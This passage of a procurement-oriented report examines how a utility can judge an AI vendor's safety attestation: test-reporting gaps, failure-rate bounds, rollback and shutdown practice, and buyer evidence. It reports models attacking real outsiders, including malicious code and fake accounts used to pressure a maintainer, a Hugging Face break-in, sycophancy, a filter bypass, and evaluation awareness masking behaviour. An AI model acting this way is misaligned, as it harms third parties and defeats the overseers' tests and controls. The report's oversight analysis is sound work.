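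If each practice is judged by its best example in any of the reports, the companies together fully met 8 of 23 criteria, partly met another 8, and did not meet the other 7. Individual tests met fewer. Anthropic's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, OpenAI's 11 of 20, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question from a test, full details of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

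These omissions can change how a reader interprets a result. OpenAI's report included a test in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better than the old one. But OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. When they tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement.

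Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not whether any of them was good. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. Even so, a buyer who saw the human scores would probably have been more concerned.

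The study covers only three reports, all older than STREAM, and other reviewers might have scored them differently. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. A buyer therefore can't use their scores to judge a system card from December 2026, but can apply the same checklist to the card the vendor cites.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the vendor states that PumpAssist stayed within its instructions in 300 simulated shifts out of 300. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how high it could plausibly be.

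Call the failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing one is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives what they call the 95% upper bound:

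p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | About 7,200 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 |

If an agent completes 300 trials without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. The agent might never fail, but 300 trials are too few for the vendor to claim that it fails less than once in a thousand. The vendor also can't repeat a failed trial without disclosing it, because one failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. This is one reason to ask about excluded runs.

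The trials also have to be independent. If the testers run each of 30 scenarios ten times, they have 300 results. But an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so the extra runs add little information about scenarios the testers didn't write. In the worst case, the test gives only as much information as 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%. An attestation should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

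The most serious weakness is that the bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose all 300 simulated shifts were ordinary ones with working sensors. Of the next 100,000 real shifts, 99,000 are also ordinary, but in 1,000 a faulty sensor sends the agent impossible readings. The bound allows up to about 990 failures in the ordinary shifts but doesn't cover the others, so the agent could fail in all of them. The total could then be nearly 2,000, and the vendor's conclusion would be wrong even though its arithmetic was correct.

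The gap is wider with attackers, because they look for whatever the testers missed and can keep trying. Suppose a filter lets through 0.5% of harmful requests, a rate that 300 trials without a failure can't rule out. An attacker who makes 200 attempts, no more sophisticated than the testers', has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The utility should therefore ask who played the attacker in a safeguard test, how long they had, and whether they could change their approach after each refusal.

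### How a sound result goes out of date

A careful result can remain true but become much less useful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

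Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The AI models had their safety classifiers off.

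Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so a vendor could truthfully write that a randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI.

That sentence would leave out how little could be concluded from the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the confidence interval was wide. The AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to more than two and a half times as high.

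Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but "no significant difference" is a poor summary of the whole trial.

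The age of the models is a separate problem. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks left. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by December the models were well over a year old. Some of what held participants back may have changed. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. People are also likely to get better at using AI than these participants were after four hours of training.

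Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A vendor selling a current model can still cite the trial, but only as evidence about mid-2025 models and novice users, and alongside any tests of the model on sale. Buyers need to know when the tested models were current, because a vendor that gives only the year of publication can make a result look newer than it is.

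The trial also shows how to disclose an interest so that readers can decide how much it matters. Hong and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. They add that the funders had no authority over the design.

### Models that recognise a test

A further weakness of clean results from behaviour tests is that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In such tests, the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended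 limits and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated.

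*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated hacking challenges, built to find out whether this was a one-off. In each challenge, the model could attack an outsider who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Claude models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or fewer.

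The much lower rates for the later Claude models may partly reflect a real improvement, but these models may also have been better at spotting that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, and the same uncertainty would apply to a vendor that cites them.

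A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake and attack the outsider more freely than it would in real life, in which case the test will overstate the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated, so a vendor shouldn't dismiss a failure on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real.

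Two of the eight models never tried to deliver the code, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The utility would learn this only if the vendor reported the reasons along with the rate.

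Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In a separate experiment based on the July incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A vendor that bases a claim about behaviour on an interview with the model should say so.

The investigation covered only hacking challenges, so it can't show how the same models would act when drafting maintenance orders. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour, and they lacked details of how the companies had trained the models.

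An earlier study by the institute shows how to report a behaviour test that found no problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also examined how well the models could tell a test from real use, and listed that ability and the narrow range of scenarios as limitations of the result.

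Developers have started to publish figures on how often models recognise tests, but buyers also need to know how that recognition affects behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is reasonable, because test recognition doesn't make the evidence less reliable if a model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

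No standard yet sets out what a vendor should disclose about this. For any behaviour test, a buyer could reasonably ask for:

- how often the model recognised or suspected the test, and how the testers measured this
- whether the people and systems in the test were real, and whether the model treated them as real
- the results for runs with and without signs of recognition, shown separately
- any change in the results when the testers made the same scenarios more realistic

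The first answer can depend heavily on the method of measurement. Mythos 5 rarely suggested unprompted that it was being tested, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a behaviour test in 45% of its answers. The third answer also needs care, because scenarios that are recognisable as tests may differ from the others in ways that also affect behaviour.

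Separate results would let the utility recalculate the upper bound on the failure rate for PumpAssist. Suppose the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 240 of the 300 clean shifts. If the utility counts only the other 60, the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

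## Statements about withholding, rolling back or constraining a model

Test results describe a model as it was before the vendor signed the attestation. If a later result is worse, or someone finds a way past the filters, the utility needs to know what the developer will do and whether PumpAssist will keep working.

Published frameworks include little about withholding, rolling back or constraining a model. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless extra safeguards reduce that risk enough, and it describes teams that investigate and contain incidents. The framework doesn't include response times, identify who can order a rollback or mention drills. OpenAI's internal incident response plan may cover all of this, but customers can't read it.

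The utility can ask nine questions about each of the three actions. No law or standard prescribes these questions, and the sample answers are fictional.

| Question | Withhold | Roll back | Constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A new version completes 20 of 40 intrusion tasks, or two reviewers object in writing | A serious fault in version 4.1 that version 3.6 doesn't have | Signs of misuse, a way around filter 7, or a government order |
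| Who may decide? | The chief safety officer | The chief safety officer | The head of operations |
| Who can do it out of hours? | Nobody needs to: no version goes out without a signature | The duty safety engineer, who reports afterwards | The duty safety engineer |
| What are the technical steps? | Keep the version off public servers and cloud partners' servers | Send all requests to 3.6 and refuse requests for 4.1 | Tighten the filter, cap requests, or disconnect the tool that proposes pump settings |
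| Which users does it affect? | Everyone except 12 vetted testers | Every customer on 4.1 | Only the accounts or functions involved |
| How fast does it take effect? | At once | 1 hour on the developer's servers, up to 24 on a cloud partner's | 15 minutes |
| What notice do buyers get? | 5 working days after the decision, if it delays a promised upgrade | A message within 1 hour of the switch | A message within 1 hour, listing the lost functions |
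| What must happen before service returns? | An outside evaluator tests stronger safeguards | A corrected version passes the test that 4.1 failed | The new filter stops the known method |
| When was the last drill, and what happened? | 3 September: the release system refused an unsigned version | 5 September: took 52 minutes, but two customers stayed on 4.1 overnight | 5 September: took 11 minutes |

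The last row is the most useful because it records something that happened, not just what the developer intends. The answers have to come from two companies, because the developer can replace version 4.1 but only the water-software company can disconnect PumpAssist's tools.

### Withholding

A developer can withhold a model entirely or release it in stages, starting with a few trusted users and adding more as the developer learns how people use it. Under vetted-user access, customers apply, the developer checks who they are and what they plan to do, and only approved accounts can use the model.

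Anthropic used both methods for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which brought together 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to secure critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

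A developer can withhold a model from the public and still let a partner host it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud service offered the model in one region, northern Virginia, to organisations on an initial allow-list. When a partner hosts a restricted model, the attestation needs to state who maintains the allow-list and who can remove a customer from it at short notice.

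On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The change may have been justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. But if a developer states its release condition when it withholds a model, buyers can later tell whether it met or dropped that condition.

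A vendor's statement should also specify whose concerns can lead it to withhold a model. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests and a small user trial had good results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had no release test for sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please, and chose to launch. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block future releases, even when test results are good.

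A model that no customer can use may still do harm from inside the company. During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) describes one of them as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and its later investigation found that this prototype was the main cause of the break-in. The utility should ask whether "withheld" means only that customers can't use the model, or that the developer has also limited its own staff's use and testing.

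### Rolling back

A developer can roll a model back only if it has kept the earlier version, has enough free computers to run it, and can restore the system prompt and filters that worked with it.

OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within days. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It started the full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

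OpenAI controlled both the model and the product and still needed a day to switch versions. A vendor that promises to switch in minutes ought to have evidence from a drill. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so a customer who noticed odd answers that weekend might not have known that the model had changed.

A rollback can miss several kinds of copy:

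- **Pinned versions.** Business customers often set their software to request one exact version, so that an update can't change its behaviour without warning. If PumpAssist always asks for version 4.1, changing the default to 3.6 does nothing. The developer can refuse requests for 4.1, but PumpAssist may then stop working.
- **Copies at cloud partners.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some developers' models on their own servers for their own customers. The developer has to coordinate with each partner, which may have different staff on duty and a different version of the filters.
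- **Fine-tuned derivatives.** If the water-software company has trained its own variant of Model M on pump data, that variant has separate weights and keeps any fault it inherited. Someone has to find it and replace it separately.

Rolling back to an earlier version can also create risks. Version 3.6 completed only 6 intrusion tasks, but it may have weaker safeguards than 4.1, and the vendor may never have tested it with PumpAssist's current tools. A rollback plan should name the version customers will get and the date the vendor last tested the product with it.

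### Constraining

Filters are the usual way to restrict a model without withdrawing it. Many are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Developers can tune them to block doubtful cases too, which catches more attacks but stops more legitimate work.

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite them. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

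A similar change could affect the utility, which might not notice. PumpAssist might send ten requests to a model while preparing one recommendation, and an older model might answer two of them. The developer would notify its direct customer, the water-software company, but the operator would learn of the change only if PumpAssist displayed the notice.

Removing a tool is cruder than adding a filter but gives more certainty. If the vendor disconnects the program through which PumpAssist proposes pump settings, no cleverly worded request can reconnect it. This works only if the agent has no other way to propose settings. An agent with a general command line might find one, so the vendor should also test the restricted product.

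Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make in a given period. If a filter lets through 0.5% of harmful requests, an attacker limited to 20 attempts a day will wait ten days on average for a success, which gives the vendor's monitoring team time to notice. An attacker with 50 accounts will wait only a few hours. Limits can also inconvenience honest customers when their usage spikes, for example during a storm, when PumpAssist has to process far more alarms than usual.

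### The June 2026 shutdown

The most drastic restriction is to turn a model off for everyone. Anthropic did this to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that day, it received a US government order under export-control law. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

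Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that business customers received no notice and had no say.

The government was reacting to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. A complete shutdown looks disproportionate on the public evidence, but much of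 that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, after what the Commerce Secretary called "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5, the public model, had been unavailable for almost 19 days when it came back the next day on the platforms Anthropic controls, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also records. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer.

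A vendor can't predict such an order, but it can state in advance how precisely it could comply. If it can identify users by country, customer and function, it may be able to cut off only the group the order names. Otherwise, an order against a few users may stop the service for everyone, as it did in June. The vendor also can't promise that the controls won't return. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change, and Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for doing so.

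### How long a response takes

Vendors like to advertise how quickly they can switch a model off, but most of the harm may happen before anyone decides to do so. Suppose Model M handles 50,000 requests an hour and, because of a fault, gives 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 requests. That makes 10 harmful outputs an hour. If the developer takes 20 hours to detect the fault, 3 hours to decide what to do and 1 hour to switch versions, the total is:

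harmful outputs = requests per hour × harmful share × (hours to detect + decide + switch)

= 50,000 × 0.0002 × (20 + 3 + 1) = 240

A developer that attests only to switching within an hour covers just the period in which 10 of those 240 outputs occur. Halving the switching time would prevent 5 harmful outputs, while halving the detection time would prevent 100. The developer therefore has to state all three times in the attestation.

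The calculation assumes that the switch reaches every copy. If 5% of requests come from software pinned to the old model or from a cloud partner that is slow to switch, and they keep reaching that model for ten more days, they add 120 harmful outputs. The calculation also assumes that harmful outputs are equally serious and evenly spread, which they rarely are. Attackers who discover a gap tend to use it heavily, and a single successful attack on a treatment plant could matter more than the other 239 outputs combined.

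Detection time is hard to measure because a developer may not know when a fault began. One method is to plant harmful test requests among ordinary ones and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice them. Another is to report past incidents, including any that outsiders spotted first.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how these delays occur. OpenAI's technical report describes a first alert on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert, on 5 July, the company took an affected software service offline and made repairs. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

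The models first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. About 97% of the time between the first confirmed data loss and the start of the shutdown passed before that alert. By then, Hugging Face had found and disclosed the intrusion itself, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July.

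Completing the shutdown took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that every task using the prototype's model family was off. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint, a saved copy from the same family, still running with little traffic. An executive who attested on 24 July that the whole family was off would have been sincere but wrong. Before a developer can attest that it has stopped a model, it needs a complete inventory of the model's copies.

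OpenAI has since set tighter targets for its research systems. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and plans to define who can pause activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

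According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight. The targets also apply to research, so a vendor can't cite them as response times for a customer's product.

Many of these events fell outside office hours. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came on a Saturday and two Sundays, OpenAI recognised its GPT-4o problem on a Sunday, and the export order arrived late on a Friday. If only the chief safety officer can approve a rollback and can't be reached until Monday, the model stays in use until then, even if switching takes only an hour.

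### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that once those files spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the model, warn people and publish a better version, but it can't roll back copies on other people's computers.

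Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and exercises, while keeping general coding skills. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

The reduction was modest, and AsiaOne reports that the new model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". People who download the model can also train it further, perhaps on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Because the data was removed, an attacker would have to do this extra training, which takes time and skill but is still possible.

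Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced access through the company's website and developer service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still tighten a filter, block an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can use such a period as its last safety test, and its attestation should state what it monitored and what would have made it withhold the weights.

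For an open-weight model, the answers about withholding matter most, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers can still roll back or restrict its own copy. If the water-software company built PumpAssist on Kimi, it would have to answer most of the nine questions itself, including who monitors the model at weekends.

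According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot argues that these models also help defenders, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. Both points apply to a water utility, which may run old control software that needs checking and may also be a target.

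Permanence also appeals to buyers, because nobody can take away a model they have downloaded. After the June shutdown, five US senators warned that unpredictable restrictions give companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to Spencer Fane. A utility that chooses an open-weight model for this reason avoids sudden withdrawal, but accepts that the developer can't fix or stop the copies that attackers hold.

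### Stopping the model without stopping the plant

The utility wants the developer to stop a dangerous model quickly, but it also wants PumpAssist to keep running. It is likely to favour the second aim because much of the harm from a misused model falls on strangers, while an outage disrupts the utility's own staff.

A contract can make this worse if it requires the vendor to pay the utility for every hour of downtime, because the vendor then has a reason to spend longer checking an alert before acting. In the worked example, six extra hours of checking would allow 60 more harmful outputs. A better contract would excuse the vendor for the outage when the safety reason is genuine, but hold it responsible if it can't provide the fallback it promised.

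The fallback might be an earlier version of the model, a different developer's model, or no AI at all. An earlier version is usually the quickest to install, but it may share the fault. During the June shutdown, a product able to switch to an older Anthropic model would have kept working, because the order covered only two models. If an order or technical failure had affected the whole company, the product would have needed a second supplier. Spencer Fane recommends documented migration plans, tested failover (switching to a backup), a target time for recovery, and the right to use a competitor's model during a disruption.

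A second supplier costs money and adds work. The vendor has to adapt its prompts and tools to another model and repeat its behaviour tests, and the utility needs a risk statement for that model too. This is probably not worthwhile for an agent that only drafts maintenance orders, since staff can write the orders themselves for a few weeks. It is easier to justify for an agent that monitors hundreds of sites around the clock.

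Notice periods should depend on the reason for the change. These are reasonable starting points for the utility, not an established standard:

| Reason | Notice before the change | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement of a version | Six months | The replacement, at least two months early, for testing |
| Restriction with no urgent danger | 14 days | A list of the functions that will change |
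| Urgent safety problem | None | A message within an hour, the fallback, and written reasons within two working days |
| Government order | None, if the order takes effect at once | A message as soon as the law allows, and any known conditions for return |

The emergency exception has to be narrow enough to prevent abuse. A vendor that is short of computing power might call a withdrawal a safety measure to avoid giving six months' notice. The exception could apply only when the vendor has credible evidence that serious harm is happening or may happen before the normal notice period ends. The vendor needn't prove this before acting, because that would cause the delay the exception is meant to avoid. It can explain its decision afterwards, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

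A better fallback reduces the utility's losses from a false alarm and makes it easier for the utility to accept a developer that stops first and investigates later. The utility can test its fallback without the vendor's help by turning PumpAssist off for a full day, at least once on a weekend, and recording which tasks the operators struggle to do without it.

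## Evidence a buyer can ask for without seeing weights or prompts

The utility can switch PumpAssist off for a day without anyone's permission, but it needs help from the vendor, the developer or an outsider to check most of an attestation. It can still reasonably ask for a good deal of evidence without seeing the weights or the confidential test questions.

### Eight kinds of evidence

The table lists the easiest evidence to get first. The order and the costs are rough judgments, and a cooperative vendor may offer something near the bottom before something near the top.

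| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost to the vendor | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system card and framework | What the developer has told everyone | Whether it is true, and whether it applies to PumpAssist | Nothing extra | Anyone |
| Completed form that cites documents | That a named person made exact claims, which someone can later compare with the records | Whether the records support the claims | A few days of staff time | Almost any buyer, before it signs |
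| Redacted report, with a reason for each redaction | What the developer recorded about its tests, in the visible parts | The hidden parts | One or two weeks of legal and security review | Large buyers, and small ones if a copy already exists |
| Letter from an outside evaluator | Which version the evaluator tested, what it could see and what it found | Everything outside that scope | Little, if the evaluation has already happened | Large buyers, or every customer if the developer shares one letter |
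| Supervised reading of confidential reports | That the records exist and match the claims the reader checks | Whether the records are accurate | A secure room or viewer, and someone to supervise | Governments, large buyers and groups |
| Answers from the responsible staff | Whether the people who did the work can explain it | Whatever they forget, don't know or won't discuss | Several hours of scarce specialists' time | Governments, large buyers and groups |
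| Test account | How the product handles the buyer's own tasks | Rare failures, and abilities behind the safeguards | Computing and support | Most buyers for a basic trial, larger ones for a proper test |
| Independent assessor of the buyer's choice | What an outsider who answers to the buyer concludes | Anything the assessor couldn't see | Weeks of staff time, and some risk of leaks | Governments, the largest customers and groups |

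A redacted report is more useful when the vendor gives specific reasons for the redactions. "Confidential" could cover anything. If the vendor instead writes "we removed four test questions that would help an attacker", the utility knows what is missing and that the results are still there. A score by itself rarely helps an attacker, so the utility should question any redaction that hides one.

For a supervised reading, the utility's security officer signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the full report in a room or a locked online viewer that the developer controls. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. An officer with two hours should probably trace a single claim, such as the score of 11, back to the individual runs and check whether the developer left any out, rather than read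 from page one. METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer by making a similar comparison.

If the developer refuses a reading, the utility can ask for a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The utility could ask whether any unpublished result contradicts section 5 of the test report. Answering takes the developer almost no effort, and a false "no" would be hard to excuse later.

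An hour with the engineers who ran the test may be more useful than another document, as long as the sales team doesn't answer for them. The utility might ask which result surprised them, or what score would have changed the decision to release. It should write down the answers and ask the vendor to confirm them, because people misremember and an unrecorded conversation is useless in a dispute.

Most vendors offer a trial, but a proper test account is harder to get. It has to stay on one version and allow hundreds of requests. The buyer also needs written permission to send prompts that look like attacks, or the developer's monitoring may suspend the account during the test.

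An assessor chosen by the buyer is the hardest to arrange, because the developer has to trust a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect confidential material before they receive any, and to receive only the minimum they need. Both conditions are reasonable, but a flat refusal on grounds of secrecy is less reasonable because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, AI companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers.

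### Bargaining power

A small utility has little influence over a frontier developer. The water-software company has more because it buys far more of the developer's service, so the utility should ask the company to pass its requests on to the developer. Both have the most influence before they sign or renew a contract.

Many public buyers may not be asking for evidence. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 3.0% with cybersecurity. The figures don't show how often a state asked for more and was refused, but they suggest that contracts often contain little about evidence. The federation wants states to require a vendor fact sheet before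 awarding or renewing a contract, and a completed attestation form could serve as that fact sheet.

Buyers can also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that other governments can adopt without repeating the work. If 60 utilities split the cost of the lowest level of audit, which Brundage and colleagues priced at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000. The federation warns that this arrangement concentrates risk, because every government that adopts the contract is bound by its weak clauses.

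### Describing an evaluator's access

A letter stating only that "an independent firm tested the model" is nearly worthless. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of structured access that makes letters about outside testing easier to write and compare. It covers what the evaluator could do with the model, what the developer told the evaluator, and how long the work lasted.

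Access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine the type of model access with the information and time an evaluator gets.

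| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, tools, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
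| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the responses of the filters | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in service | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

These access levels describe what an evaluator could see and do. They are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

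Charnock and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as requiring at least AL1, and they think developers could offer AL2 today. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Some evaluators get less than AL1. METR, for example, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended minimum.

Depth in one respect can't always make up for a shortage in another. A hidden backdoor, for example, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. The letter should therefore describe each kind of access separately. An invented letter about Model M might read:

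> We had Model M 4.1 for ten business days, from 8 to 21 September 2026, and tested it only for hacking. We could switch off its filters and read its reasoning, but we could not fine-tune it or examine its internal workings. The developer told us its own score but did not show us the transcripts. The developer could correct factual errors in this letter but could not stop us from sending it.

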